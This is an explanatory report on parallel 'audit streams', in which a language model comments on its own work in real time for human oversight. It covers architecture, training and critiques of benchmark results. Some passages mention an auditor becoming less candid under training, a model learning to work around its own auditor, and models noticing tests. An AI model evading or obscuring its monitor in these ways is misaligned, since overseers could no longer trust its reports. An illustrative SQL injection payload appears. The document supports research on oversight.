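# Parallel audit streams: watching a language model's behaviour while it works

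## What an audit stream is, and the case for using one

An audit stream is a commentary that a language model writes on its own work while doing it. Ordinary language models write a single stream of text, but researchers have recently trained models to write several in parallel. One stream can contain the solution to a task while another comments on it, for example by noting that a number is wrong or a command looks dangerous. Someone reading the comments might then be able to step in before a mistake does harm.

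Su, Yang, Li and Geiping built such a text model in *Multi-Stream LLMs* (May 2026) and tested it at fairly small sizes. So far, no company appears to run a product with a built-in audit stream.

### From one line of text to several

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces each token with a forward pass, one run of the whole network that predicts the next token from the text so far. During the pass, a mechanism called attention lets the model draw on earlier tokens, some more heavily than others. The model then adds the new token to the text and runs again, so a long answer takes thousands of passes.

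Developers turn this machine into an assistant by means of a chat format. They train the model on transcripts in which markers divide the text into messages: the developer's instructions, the user's question, the assistant's reply, the output of a tool such as a web search. Many recent models also write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in words, before they reply. Hsu, Buffelli and colleagues (2025), in *Group Think*, put the procedure in two lines:

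X = Think(I)
Y = Answer(I, X)

Here I is the input, X the chain of thought and Y the answer. The same network produces X and then Y. *Asynchronous Reasoning* (Yakushev, Babina and colleagues, 2025) calls this the read-think-answer cycle and points out that the thinking phase can last minutes, during which the model takes in no new input and shows none of its results.

The cause is mostly that all the messages share one sequence, and each forward pass adds one token to the end of it. A token in the chain of thought cannot also be part of the answer. If the user types a correction while the model is writing, it cannot be added to the sequence until the current message ends. The software around the model can cut the message short and insert the correction, but then the unfinished thought is lost. Many users of coding agents (models that use tools to edit and run code) have seen an agent start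 in the wrong direction and had no good way to tell it before it finished.

Su and colleagues replace the single sequence with a separate sequence of tokens, called a stream, for each role. Each forward pass is one step, in which the model reads the newest token of every input stream and may add one token to every output stream. They show this as a table with a row for each step and a column for each stream. The table below uses that layout for an invented example. Each cell holds a word or two where a real model would have one token, and a dash marks an empty slot.

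| Step | User | Task stream | Audit stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three pens | – | – |
| 2 | at 4 euros, | – | – |
| 3 | minus a | 3 × 4 | – |
| 4 | 2-euro | = 12, | – |
| 5 | voucher | so you | 12 correct |
| 6 | – | pay 12 | – |
| 7 | – | euros. | voucher missing |
| 8 | – | No: 10. | – |

The model starts its sum before the user has finished the question. In row 6 it makes a mistake by leaving out the voucher. Each new token depends on the contents of all the streams in earlier rows, so the audit stream can flag the mistake in row 7 at the earliest, and the task stream can respond to the flag in row 8 at the earliest. In a chat format, the model would have read the whole question and written the whole answer before checking its work.

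The same arrangement lets a user interrupt. In a hypothetical example from Su and colleagues, a user asks how gradient descent works, then asks for no maths halfway through the reply. The model drops its sentence about partial derivatives and compares the process to a rolling ball. They also print a real run of their largest model, which has begun to plan a 500-word essay on caffeine and sleep when the user asks for a haiku about a cat instead. The change of plan appears in the thinking streams within a few rows, and in the visible output soon afterwards.

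### What counts as an audit stream

The task stream is where the model does its work. An audit stream is another stream, written by the same model, that follows the input and the task stream as they grow and comments on them. In an example from Su and colleagues, the model writes a login function, and a warning about a security hole appears in the audit stream while the model is still writing the code.

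People confuse audit streams with four older things that look similar. One example is enough to distinguish them. Suppose a model is writing a script to free up disk space, and line 40 deletes the only backup. With an audit stream, the model's own remark, "line 40 deletes the only backup", appears next to line 41 or 42 while the model is still writing the script.

A chain of thought is the reasoning by which the model gets to the action. For example, before writing line 40 of a script, the model might write "the backup is the largest file, so remove that". This sentence may reveal a lot, but the model wrote it as a step towards producing the script, and nobody asked the model to look for faults in the script. An audit stream doesn't help produce the script, except that the model may correct itself after a remark.

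In a reflection pass, a model reviews its own finished work. In the test case, the model writes all 90 lines, then rereads them and reports the problem with line 40. Its remark may match the audit stream's word for word, but it comes later, and the user has to wait for an extra round of writing.

An external monitor is a separate model or classifier that reads another model's text or internal activity. For example, a second model could receive the script line by line and raise an alarm at line 40. External monitors and audit streams can both work live, but they differ in which model produces the report. The external monitor has its own weights (the numbers that training fixes in a network) and perhaps its own training history, and it has access only to what someone passes to it.

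A log is a stored record. For example, an engineer opens Friday's log on Monday and finds the deletion. An audit stream that nobody reads until Monday has also become a log, even though the model wrote its commentary as it worked, because nobody was overseeing the model at the time.

### Where the idea came from

The first models with parallel streams handled sound. An older voice assistant uses a chain of separate programs to detect speech, transcribe it, draft a reply with a language model and read the reply aloud. The chain takes several seconds and is designed for people who speak one at a time, but *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that overlapping speech makes up 10 to 20% of spoken time. The paper's model, from the laboratory Kyutai, keeps the user's audio and its own audio in separate streams, both of which advance 12.5 times a second. It always listens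 and always produces sound, if only near-silence, so it doesn't divide the conversation into turns. In practice it responds in about 200 milliseconds. The paper names one forerunner, dGSLM, which also gave each speaker a stream but could not run live.

Moshi also writes text, in a stream called Inner Monologue. This stream holds the words Moshi is about to say, and predicting them just before the audio makes the speech more coherent. Despite its name, the stream contains no private reflection or commentary. Moshi showed that a single network can run several streams at once, and speech researchers still build on it. *RetroThinker* (2026) describes the same three streams (user audio, system text and system audio) as its background.

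Training data for parallel streams is easier to find in speech than in text. Défossez and colleagues could train on 2,000 hours of telephone calls in which each speaker has a separate channel. Hardly any comparable records exist of someone solving a problem in one column and auditing the work in the next, so Su and colleagues had to use other language models to write their training examples.

In 2025 two groups got text models to run in parallel without training them to do so. In *Hogwild! Inference*, Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues (2025) let several instances of the same model write at once into a shared cache, the memory that holds the tokens a model has already processed. Each instance could read the others' text as it appeared. Existing reasoning models such as QwQ-32B did this fairly well. They divided up the task, and Rodionov and colleagues saw them cross-check one another's work.

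The *Group Think* method of Hsu and colleagues is close to this, and its formula shows exactly what changes. In an ordinary chain of thought the next token depends on the input and on the one line written so far. With N thinkers, the next token of thinker n depends on the input and on the partial text of all of them:

next token of thinker n = Think(I, X₁, X₂, … , X_N)

where each X is one thinker's text up to the current step. A thinker can therefore break off in mid-sentence when another is better placed to carry on. On listing, divide-and-conquer and programming tasks, N thinkers progressed about N times as fast as one until the task was nearly complete. Hsu and colleagues counted tokens per thinker, though, and not seconds on a clock. They regard the results as a floor, since nobody had trained the models to work like this.

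Neither method gives any worker the job of auditor, and the cross-checking that Rodionov and colleagues observed was a by-product. Yakushev and colleagues came closer to oversight with a private thinking stream that can pause a harmful answer. Su and colleagues then added training in May 2026, fine-tuning existing models on examples in the table format so that each stream has a set role. One of the roles they tried was auditor.

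Other researchers have mostly focused on the speed of parallel streams. *Streaming Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes both Group Think and the multi-stream model as using streaming mainly to save time, with any gain in quality a side effect. The survey part of *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) credits streams that can read each other's thoughts with faster coordination and, in some recent work, with safer reasoning. These benefits are still quite different from a person being able to watch a model and stop it.

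### The case for oversight

Su and colleagues claim in one line of their impact statement that "internal streams support real-time human oversight of model behavior", but they do not set out the argument for it. The five-premise argument below is this report's reconstruction.

1. The audit stream finds what matters while there is still time to act.
2. What the model writes in its internal streams matches what it is doing.
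3. The auditor does not fail whenever the task stream fails.
4. Training does not spoil any of this.
5. A person can take in the report and act on it.

If all five hold, an overseer (the person who receives reports about the model and can stop it) can prevent harm that would otherwise be discovered only afterwards. None of them has to hold perfectly. An auditor that catches one in three serious faults is useful, provided nobody checks less carefully because of it. But each has to hold to some degree, and success on one does little to make up for failure on another.

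The main advantage of an audit stream over a reflection pass is that it leaves time to respond to a fault, and how much time depends on the fault. In the table above, the flag came one step after the slip, and the delay did no harm. But if an agent runs each command as soon as it has written it, a remark one step after the deletion of a backup is too late. The auditor would have to catch the plan before the agent acted on it, or the surrounding software would have to hold commands back until the auditor had a chance to check them. The stream also has to catch faults that matter. If it reliably spots only arithmetic slips and formatting errors, it may improve the answers a good deal and still give an overseer nothing to act on.

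It is harder to tell whether the internal streams match the model's behaviour. A single chain of thought has to carry the steps that lead to the answer, so a worry that contributes nothing to those steps easily drops out. Su and colleagues suppose that spare streams let the model express such worries. They call it sub-vocalisation when a consideration, such as a suspicion that the question is a test, appears in an internal stream but not in the visible answer. If they are right, parallel streams would raise monitorability, which is how well an outside reader can tell from a model's written reasoning what the model is doing. But an audit stream is also text that the model has learned to produce, and it can read like a frank inspection while having little to do with the computation that chose the next command.

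An audit stream can accurately report what the model has learned and still miss an error, because it shares its weights with the task stream and so has the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose the model has wrongly learned that some drug dose is safe. It writes the dose in the task stream and approves it in the audit stream, and the approval accurately reflects what it has learned. Using the same network lets the audit stream draw on everything in the task stream, token by token, but also makes it a poor source of second opinions. An external monitor has access to less information, but its gaps in knowledge are more likely to be different from the model's.

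Training could unintentionally make a good auditor less candid. Developers improve models by rewarding results, and if a candid remark ever lowers the model's reward, training will favour models that make fewer of them. The misbehaviour may then continue while the written reasoning stops showing it, which researchers call obfuscation. Su and colleagues say they train the audit stream alongside the task stream, not against it. But that describes their own recipe, on models that had little training by industry standards. A developer who rewards an agent for finished tasks over a long training run would have to take care to avoid setting the two streams against each other.

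Finally, in the monitorability tests that Su and colleagues ran, the reader was another language model, which judged text after the tested model had finished writing it. No person watched a live stream with the means to halt it. The tested model had eight thinking streams, including one for checking and general scepticism. A human overseer would have to notice the one remark that mattered, judge it correctly and stop the agent before its next action.

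## How an audit stream is built and run

In *Multi-Stream LLMs*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) took existing Qwen models, which anyone can download, and changed which earlier tokens each new token may draw on, how the model tells the streams apart, and what examples it learns from. For the audit experiments they used small models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. Their released code gives these models separate streams for the user's input, the solution and the audit. Yakushev and colleagues, whose method needs no training, list fine-tuning as a possible improvement, whereas Su and colleagues rely mainly on it.

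### Which tokens can depend on which

An ordinary language model assigns a text y the probability

p(y) = ∏ₜ p( y(t) | y(1…t−1) )

where y(t) is the token at position t, the bar means "given", and ∏ₜ means the product over all positions.

For H streams, Su and colleagues use a product over streams as well as positions (their equation 1):

p(y₁, …, y_H) = ∏ₕ ∏ₜ p( yₕ(t) | yₕ(1…t−1), yⱼ(1…t−1) for every j ≠ h )

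Here h is the number of a stream, yₕ(t) is the token in that stream at step t, and j stands for each of the other streams in turn. For example, the audit stream's token at step 20 depends on the first 19 tokens of each of the audit stream, the task stream and the user's input, but not on any token at step 20. This is why the model can choose a whole row of tokens in one forward pass, and why the flag in the voucher example came a row after the mistake.

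Earlier systems for parallel reasoning mostly kept their branches apart. In Multiverse, which Su and colleagues describe as a strong motivation for their work, the branches share a beginning and then run separately until a later stage merges them. An auditor in such a branch could not see the solution until it was finished, so its audit would amount to a reflection pass.

Inside the network, a mask enforces the dependence rule. The mask is a grid of ones and zeros that tells the attention mechanism which pairs of tokens it may connect. For a token in stream h at step t, looking at a token in stream j at step s, equation 2 of the paper sets

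M = 1 if s < t, and M = 0 otherwise.

The right-hand side depends only on time, not on the streams h and j, so the auditor has access to the same past as the task stream and every other stream.

### Telling the streams apart

A transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) has no built-in sense of order, so developers have to supply each token's position. Qwen models do this with rotary position embedding, or RoPE. Attention compares a query vector from the token that is looking with a key vector from the token it is looking at, and RoPE rotates both vectors by an angle that grows with position:

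q = R(t) W_q x, k = R(s) W_k x′

Here x and x′ are the vectors for the two tokens, W_q and W_k are weight matrices the model has already learned, and R(t) and R(s) are the rotations for positions t and s. When the network multiplies q by k, the two rotations partly cancel, so the positions affect the result only through the distance t − s.

Su and colleagues number the positions in each stream separately, starting from zero. The previous token in a stream is therefore one place back, as it was in the model's original training, and a remark at step 20 has nearly the same position as the code written at step 19. Numbering the tokens of all streams in a single sequence, step by step, would put the previous token of the same stream three places back in a three-stream model. Placing one stream after another would put the audit of the first line of a 1,000-token program about 1,000 positions away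 from that line.

The paper compares this scheme of separate counters with four other families of position encoding on IFEval, a benchmark of about 500 prompts with instructions that software can check, such as a word limit. Under loose scoring, which forgives stray formatting, the 4-billion-weight model followed 60.2% of the individual instructions, against 54.8% for the best alternative. The paper claims the best score on all four measures, but in its own table an alternative that rotates each stream's position vectors by a different angle scores higher on both strict measures, by 49.4% to 47.7% and by 36.4% to 35.9%. On this evidence, separate counters look like a reasonable choice but not a clearly superior one. IFEval also measures how well a model follows instructions, which is fairly different from how well it audits.

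Separate counters create a new problem, since the twentieth token of the task stream and the twentieth token of the audit stream now have the same position. To keep them distinct, Su and colleagues add a stream embedding:

x = Embed(token) + eₕ

Embed(token) is the usual vector for a word or piece of a word, and eₕ is one extra vector for stream h, which the model learns during fine-tuning. The word "return" therefore has a slightly different input vector in a program than in a comment about the program. The network otherwise treats the two in the same way.

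The largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, needed a further change because it mixes ordinary attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of a record of every token. It is hard to update one summary from several streams at once, so Su and colleagues gave each stream its own. Information passes between the streams only through the ordinary attention layers. The model has ten streams: eight for thinking, one for the user's input and one for the visible answer.

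### What the training rewards

The model learns by imitation. It reads an example in the table format, predicts the next token in each stream and is adjusted according to how much probability it gave to the right one. The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

L = Σₕ (1/nₕ) Σₜ −log p( yₕ(t) | context )

where the context is the multi-stream text that the mask allows, Σ means a sum, and nₕ is the number of valid token positions in stream h. The term −log p is near zero when the model gave the right token a high probability, and large when it gave it a low one.

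Dividing by nₕ matters for an auditor because comments are often shorter than the work they are about. Suppose a task stream has 900 tokens and its audit stream has 100. If the loss were a plain average over all tokens, the audit stream would get a tenth of the weight, and the model could learn to solve tasks well while learning little about auditing. Averaging within each stream first gives the two streams equal weight, so each audit token counts nine times as much as each task token.

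Su and colleagues also tried a variant that gives extra weight to tokens that depend on other streams. To get a token's initial weight, they divide the probability the model assigns it with all the streams visible by the probability it assigns with only the token's own stream visible. If the word "voucher" in an audit stream has a probability of 0.4 with the task in view and 0.05 without it, its initial weight is 8. They cap extreme ratios, then rescale the weights to average one within each stream. An auditor could fill a lot of space with phrases such as "let me check this step", which it can predict well without looking at the task. In training, the variant gives less weight to those phrases and more to words that refer to the work. Su and colleagues say it helps with imbalance between the streams' losses.

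Both versions of the loss reward the model for reproducing the remarks in its training data, whether or not they are true. Reproducing a false alarm earns as much credit as reproducing a sound warning, so the auditor's quality depends heavily on the training examples.

Training processes a whole example at once, so the table of streams must become a single line of tokens. Su and colleagues go through the table row by row, taking the first token of each stream, then the second token of each stream, and so on. They call this shortcut interleaved packing. It makes the mask almost the same as that of an ordinary one-stream model, for which very fast software already exists. However, the ordinary mask lets a token draw on everything to its left, including tokens from its own row in streams that come earlier in the order. An audit token could then draw on the task token right beside it, which equation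 2 forbids.

Su and colleagues call this leakage benign because the tokens in a row are simultaneous states of parallel streams, not future tokens that the model is supposed to predict. This seems right, since a transformer normally reads one row and predicts the next. Every stream has finished row 20 by the time the model reads it, so seeing another stream's token in that row reveals nothing about row 21. The leak could slightly change the timing, so that a remark reaches another stream a row sooner or later than the equations suggest. Su and colleagues argue that the leak is benign but report no experiment comparing a model trained with it to one trained without it.

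### Where the examples come from

Su and colleagues use two methods to get training examples out of other language models.

In the first, a language model rewrites an existing question and answer so that the reply begins before the question has ended. The technique comes from simultaneous translation, where it is called wait-k because the interpreter starts after hearing k words. The reply opens with a stock phrase like "Sure, I'll begin working on this" and continues as more of the question arrives. Su and colleagues vary the phrase and the starting point so that the trained model learns to start at different moments.

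This method can let the writing model use information it is supposed to ignore. The prompt contains the full question and a reference answer, labelled "for reference only", with an instruction to write as if the model had seen just the first few words. If the question is "What is 15% of 80?", for example, the model might write a reply containing the number 12 when the user has typed only "What is 15%". A model trained on that example would learn to give answers without the information needed to work them out.

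A second language model therefore checks the timing. It receives the streams with every token numbered by step and looks for any token that needs information from a later one. It does not check whether the mathematics is correct. Su and colleagues discard the examples that fail or generate them again under stricter constraints. The printed instructions are looser than equation 1 in one respect, because they let a token rely on tokens in its own row from lower-numbered streams. An audit remark in the training data might then respond to a task token in the same row. The trained model cannot see that token in time, so it could only reproduce the remark by guessing what the task stream was about to write. The error is only one row, but it nudges the auditor towards commenting on what it expects instead of what the task stream has written.

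The last stage is a quality filter. Another language model scores each stream for fluency, repetition and completeness, and then scores how well the streams do their separate jobs. According to the appendix, an audit stream has to examine both the user's input and the solution, "providing meaningful verification rather than superficial agreement". This requirement matters most for oversight, because an auditor that learned from examples full of "looks good so far" would keep writing that whatever the task stream did.

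The filter prompt printed later in the same appendix covers much less. It instructs the judge to check only the structure and language of each stream, not whether an answer is correct. The judge rejects streams that break off in mid-sentence, repeat themselves, contain garbled characters or lack a proper final label. It has no instruction to reject an audit that agrees with everything. Su and colleagues may have used another prompt for that, or may never have enforced the requirement, and the published prompts do not settle the question. The printed prompt applies to datasets with a fixed set of answers and requires every stream to end with one of them. In those examples the auditor finishes with its own verdict, which makes it something like a second solver that has been following the first one's work.

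In the second method, Su and colleagues ask a very capable model to write the whole conversation as a table, one row at a time, so no rewriting is needed. The model cannot use row 30 in row 29 because it has not written row 30 yet, so the format prevents most cheating. They made the training data for their ten-stream models this way, using Claude Opus models to write 3,864 conversations of about 100 rows each. The writing model still fills in each row from left to right, so the text in one cell can depend on the cell to its left.

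These are small amounts of data. Su and colleagues tested the auditor mainly on logic puzzles, for which they trained on about 8,000 examples. They went through the examples three times on four graphics processors. They consider how quickly a model can learn the format to be one of its strengths.

### Running the model

The trained model writes to all its output streams together, one row per forward pass. It often has nothing to write in one of them, so it predicts an empty slot there. For example, there is little to audit in the first few words of a solution. The software hides empty slots from later attention and stores nothing for them in the cache, so a mostly empty audit stream takes up almost no memory. The model still predicts an empty slot the same way it predicts a word. When an audit stream is empty next to a dangerous command, the model has given the empty slot a high enough probability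 to choose it, and it learned when to leave a slot empty from the same synthetic examples.

An extra stream adds little time because a graphics processor serving a single user spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. It has to fetch all the model's weights to produce each token. Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) estimate in *Run One, Get Two* that the processor does roughly one arithmetic operation per byte fetched, far below what the hardware can do. Once it has fetched the weights, it can use them on three tokens almost as quickly as on one.

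The number of forward passes depends on the longest stream. The 900-token solution and its 100-token audit need 1,000 passes when written one after the other, but only 900 in parallel, provided the auditor finishes before the solver does. The theoretical H-fold speedup that Su and colleagues mention applies only when all H streams are equally long and busy. An auditor that keeps writing after the solution is complete delays the end of the run, and some of its remarks come too late to help the solver.

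The task stream does not have to wait for the auditor. The model could leave its task slot empty for a few steps while the audit catches up, but it will do so only if it has learned to. Otherwise, the surrounding software has to impose any pause.

### The login example, row by row

Su and colleagues invented their login example to show the format, and it is not a recorded output. It has a code stream, which is the task stream here, an audit stream and a thinking stream that coordinates the two. Put together, the code stream reads:

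```
def login(user, pw):
    token = db.query("SELECT * WHERE user=" + user)
    if not token: return False
    return token
```

The second line adds whatever the visitor typed as a username to a command and sends that command to a database. If a visitor types `x OR 1=1`, the command gains a condition that is always true, and the database may return every account it holds. Programmers call this an SQL injection, after the language used to write such commands.

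The audit stream's warning, "raw SQL injection risk!", is spread over four rows of this table. The last column, derived from equation 2, gives the newest piece of code that each audit entry could be based on.

| Row | Code stream | Audit stream | Newest code visible to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | `.query(` | – | `= db` |
| 8 | `"SELECT` | raw | `.query(` |
| 9 | `* WHERE` | SQL | `"SELECT` |
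| 10 | `user="` | injection | `* WHERE` |
| 11 | `+ user)` | risk! | `user="` |
| 12 | `if not` | – | `+ user)` |

When the auditor writes "raw" in row 8, it can see that a function called login takes a username and a password and is about to query a database, but it cannot yet see the word SELECT. When it writes "injection" in row 10, it has seen the start of a database command but nothing about how the username will get into it. In row 11 it can see that the quoted text closes straight after `user=`, which strongly suggests that something is about to be attached. The attachment itself, `+ user)`, is in row 11, so the auditor can see it only from row 12, when the warning is already complete.

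The auditor in this example is predicting a flaw before the line is finished, and the prediction happens to be right. A more careful programmer could have started the line the same way and then passed the username to the database separately, which is the standard protection. The auditor would already have written the first three words of its warning, and they would have been a false alarm. A developer could reduce false alarms by training the auditor to wait for the end of a line, but the warnings would then come later.

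The code stream has access to the warning after the same delay of one row. It can use "raw SQL injection" in row 11, as it writes `+ user)`, and the complete warning, including "risk!", from row 12, where it writes `if not`. In principle, the model had enough of the warning in row 11 to complete the line differently. In the example it doesn't, and it never repairs the line. The thinking stream writes "agree" and "flag it", while the code stream continues to the next statement. A stream can only grow at its end, so even a model that acted on the warning would have to write a corrected version further down, and the surrounding software would need a way to tell which version to use.

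The auditor's other remark, that the function sets no limit on failed logins, is also fair. But neither remark covers the fact that the function never uses the password. It takes `pw` in the first line and then ignores it, so anyone who knows a username can log in. This is probably just an effect of fitting a program into 17 rows, and it would be silly to count it against a model that did not write it. Still, it shows that two sensible warnings can make code look checked when it still contains a worse fault.

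In a real run the timing would be less neat. Several cells in the example hold more than one token, so both the code and the warning would take up more rows.

### One network, open in both directions

One of the two features of this design that matter most for oversight is that the same weights generate the task stream and the audit stream. The notes with the code that Su and colleagues released describe this as "complete weight sharing between streams". They explain this because parts of the code are named after Medusa, an older method that adds separate prediction units to a model, and a programmer might wrongly conclude that each stream has its own unit. The stream embedding is the only signal of whether the network is solving or auditing, which is why there is concern that the two streams share gaps in knowledge.

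The other feature is that the auditor and the task stream can each read what the other writes. This lets the model correct itself after a remark, which is much of the method's practical appeal. But it also means that the auditor's remarks influence the model's next action, and that a model could in principle learn to work around an auditor whose every remark it can read.

Su and colleagues tested only this open arrangement. They mention several others as worth exploring: attention in one direction only, for security; partial isolation of some streams, to control which of them have access to what; and sparser patterns that skip some of the connections, for efficiency. With one-way attention, the auditor would still see everything, but the next task token would depend only on

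p( y_task(t) | y_user(1…t−1), y_task(1…t−1) )

Adding a few more zeros to the mask would prevent the audit stream from influencing the work. A person or a piece of software outside the model would then have to act on the warnings. The zeros would also have to block indirect routes. In the login example, the thinking stream reads the audit stream and the code stream reads the thinking stream, so a warning would still reach the code stream if only the direct route were blocked.

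Zibakhsh and colleagues built ToRA, a one-way safety checker for a language model that runs on a single user's machine. It produces a score rather than a commentary. The checker uses the lower half of the model unchanged, adds small trained adjustments to the weights in the upper half, and ends in a classifier that estimates, at every token, whether the response has become unsafe. It reads the model's cache of earlier tokens but writes nothing to it, and the model never has access to the checker's results. Zibakhsh and colleagues confirmed that the model's calculations were bit-for-bit identical with the checker on or off in every configuration of their core routines that they tested.

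With 2,000 tokens in the cache, ToRA added 3.5% to the time per token, while a separate safety model of the same size as the main one added 86%. With thresholds set to allow false alarms on at most 5% of safe validation responses, ToRA caught 83.6% of the unsafe responses in a test set, and the separate model caught 84.7%. So a checker can share most of a model's weights and its whole cache, without influencing what the model writes, and still recognise harmful content almost as well as a separate safety model.

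In one of their experiments, they trained the checker only on labels for finished prompts and responses. It judged complete responses well but caught only 19.9% of the unsafe ones in the test of live detection. Adding labels at 128 points within each training response raised this to 83.5%, with hardly any change in how well it judged complete responses. Apparently, a checker trained only to grade finished work is bad at noticing trouble partway through. This supports the effort Su and colleagues put into making row-by-row examples, and it is a reason to care whether the remarks in those examples appear in the right rows.

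Zibakhsh and colleagues measured accuracy only on a model with 0.6 billion weights, and they replayed existing responses through it instead of having it write new ones. Their checker also has a much narrower job than an auditor. It produces a score that can flag when a response turns harmful, but an overseer can't learn from the score what the problem is, such as a username pasted into a database command.

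## What a parallel audit catches, and how soon

Su and colleagues tested only part of the first premise, that the audit stream finds what matters while there is still time to act. They measured whether a model with an audit stream gets more answers right and how long it takes to finish, but not how many faults the auditor flags or how quickly.

### Accuracy and delay

Most of the evidence from the 1.7- and 4-billion-weight models comes from LogicNLI, a set of about 2,000 test puzzles. In each puzzle, the model reads some premises and decides whether another statement follows from them, contradicts them or does neither. The other test, MATH-500, has 500 problems from high-school competitions.

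Developers who already run a reflection pass will want to know whether an audit stream can replace it, while those who run no check will want to know the benefits and drawbacks of adding one. Su and colleagues emphasise the comparison with reflection, but their tables also include figures for the comparison with no check. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent, then delay. Every model in the table was fine-tuned for the task.

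| Setup | LogicNLI, 1.7B | LogicNLI, 4B | MATH-500, 1.7B | MATH-500, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stream, no check | 61.55 / 45.95 | 62.00 / 58.31 | 48.20 / 43.14 | 60.80 / 45.82 |
| One stream, then reflection | 64.95 / 102.08 | 65.15 / 132.85 | 52.40 / 75.92 | 59.60 / 76.89 |
| Parallel streams, no auditor | 61.25 / 38.18 | 63.55 / 47.39 | 51.60 / 22.94 | 64.00 / 26.51 |
| Parallel streams with auditor | 65.65 / 59.70 | 65.55 / 78.86 | 53.20 / 54.34 | 61.40 / 56.52 |

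The paper doesn't give a unit for its delay figures, though seconds would fit. Its definitions of delay also conflict. One is the wait from the last input token to the first answer token, and another is the time for the whole run. The rows above are probably comparable, since the one-stream results are identical in the tables with and without an auditor.

Compared with reflection, the audit stream cuts delay by about 41% on LogicNLI at both model sizes, and by a little over a quarter on MATH-500. Accuracy hardly changes. The smaller model's rise from 64.95% to 65.65% on LogicNLI is 14 puzzles out of 2,000, a gap that chance could easily produce. In a separate comparison, Su and colleagues report that the audit stream has 1.63 times the throughput of solving first and auditing afterwards. This is a good result for a developer who already planned to run a second check.

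The results look much less favourable when compared with parallel solving without an auditor. On LogicNLI, the auditor raises the smaller model's delay from 38.18 to 59.70 and the larger model's from 47.39 to 78.86. On MATH-500, it more than doubles the delay. The smaller model gains 4.4 points on LogicNLI with the auditor, more than chance would readily explain, while the larger model gains 2 points, which might be due to chance. On MATH-500, the smaller model does slightly better with the auditor and the larger one does slightly worse, by 13 problems out of 500, but both differences are too small to mean much.

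These figures don't fit the claim in the paper's appendix that an auditor running alongside adds "essentially no end-to-end delay over solving alone". The audited model is slower than parallel solving in all four columns, and also slower than ordinary one-stream solving, by 30 to 35% on LogicNLI.

This seems to be because the auditor writes more than the solver. Su and colleagues do not give the length of each stream, but they give the total number of tokens and the length of the longer stream, so the shorter one is the difference. For the 4-billion-weight model on LogicNLI, the total averages 3,777 tokens and the longer stream 2,455, which leaves 1,322 for the other. The solution also averages 1,322 tokens when there is no auditor, so the longer stream is almost certainly the audit. On these averages, the auditor keeps writing for more than 1,100 steps after the solver finishes. The gap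 is similar on MATH-500, where the solution is about 740 tokens and the audit 1,920.

So nearly half of the audit on LogicNLI, and more than half on MATH-500, comes after the work is complete. That part is effectively a reflection pass, and some or all of the improvement in accuracy may come from it. The claim about delay would be true for a user who took the solution as soon as it was ready and ignored the rest of the audit, but Su and colleagues do not report the model's accuracy in that case.

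The paper attributes the MATH-500 gains mostly to corrected formatting, not better reasoning, and suggests that tasks requiring deep global reasoning may be less suited to this kind of audit. It also reports that the number of tokens before the first answer token drops to zero, because the solver starts before the question ends. This makes the model feel responsive, but the first tokens may be just a stock opening, and the token count does not measure how soon the auditor finds a mistake.

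### What accuracy leaves out

An overseer needs three measures that they cannot get from accuracy alone: the share of faults the auditor flags (the detection rate), the share of sound work it flags by mistake (the false alarm rate), and how long it takes to flag a fault.

The smaller model's gain of 4.4 points on LogicNLI is a net gain of 88 puzzles. The auditor may have corrected 88 wrong answers and changed nothing else, or it may have corrected 300 and spoiled 212 that were right. Accuracy is the same either way, but in the second case a person watching the stream would have seen 512 objections, 212 of them wrong, and might have stopped reading.

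The auditor may also improve the answer without flagging a fault, by acting as a second solver. An overseer would then get a second opinion at the end rather than a warning when the solver went wrong.

A better test would plant errors at known steps. An experimenter could take 1,000 correct solutions, insert one error into each of 500, record the step where each error becomes visible, and run the audit stream alongside all 1,000. Flags on the altered solutions would give the detection rate and the delay, and flags on the rest would give the false alarm rate. For oversight of agents, the errors should be dangerous commands or leaked passwords, since a model that is good at spotting bad inferences may still miss bad commands.

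### How soon is soon enough

For an overseer, a "real-time" audit must give a warning early enough to change what happens, which takes more than the auditor writing while the solver writes.

Four moments matter. Call v the moment a fault becomes visible in the record, f the moment the auditor flags it, r the time it then takes to stop the model, and e the moment the harm takes effect. The detection delay is f − v, and the window for action is e − v. The audit prevents the harm if

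f + r < e

so the detection delay and the response must together fit inside the window. A delay of half a second may be excellent or useless, depending on what the model is doing.

Suppose a model runs at 50 steps a second. (If the delays above are in seconds, the two audited models ran at 31 to 41 steps a second.) The model finishes a command at step 400, and the software sends it at once. The auditor completes its warning at step 430, 0.6 seconds later. If the command deletes a file, and deletion takes a tenth of a second, the file has been gone for half a second when the warning arrives. If the command starts a ten-minute upload of customer records, only about a thousandth of the data has left by then, and software that cuts the connection on receiving the warning prevents nearly all the harm.

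The surrounding software can also change the window by holding each command until the auditor has examined it. This would prevent the deletion, but it would add a wait of at least 0.6 seconds per command, or five minutes over a run of 500 commands. A developer might hold only the commands that are hard to undo and let the rest through, with a flag afterwards if something looks wrong. Someone would then have to decide in advance which commands are hard to undo.

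An audit stream is often silent, which makes it hard to know how long to hold a command. An empty slot at step 415 may mean that the auditor has no objection, or that it hasn't finished checking the command. The software could wait a fixed 30 steps, but if some warnings take 200, it will release the commands that the auditor found hardest to judge. The average delay is therefore not enough to set the wait. It would be safer to train the auditor to write an explicit clearance whenever it has no objection, and to hold every command until it is cleared.

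An auditor can also gain time by reading the model's plan, if the model writes one down. If a plan to delete the largest file appears in the task stream at step 300, and the auditor objects by step 330, the warning comes 1.4 seconds before the command. That is ample time for software to respond, but very little for a person.

### Faults that show in unfinished text

An auditor, however fast, can't find a fault in text that the model hasn't written yet. Engineers who work on runtime verification, which means checking programs as they run, make a useful distinction here.

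A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, for example that an agent never deletes the only backup. If the agent deletes it, no later step can undo the breach, so a monitor can report it at once. A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens, for example that an agent which turns off a firewall turns it back on. However long the firewall has been off, the agent might restore it at the next step, so a monitor can't establish a breach from an unfinished record. Adding a deadline turns this requirement into a safety property. If the agent must turn the firewall back on within 100 steps, a monitor can report a breach when 100 steps have passed and the firewall is still off.

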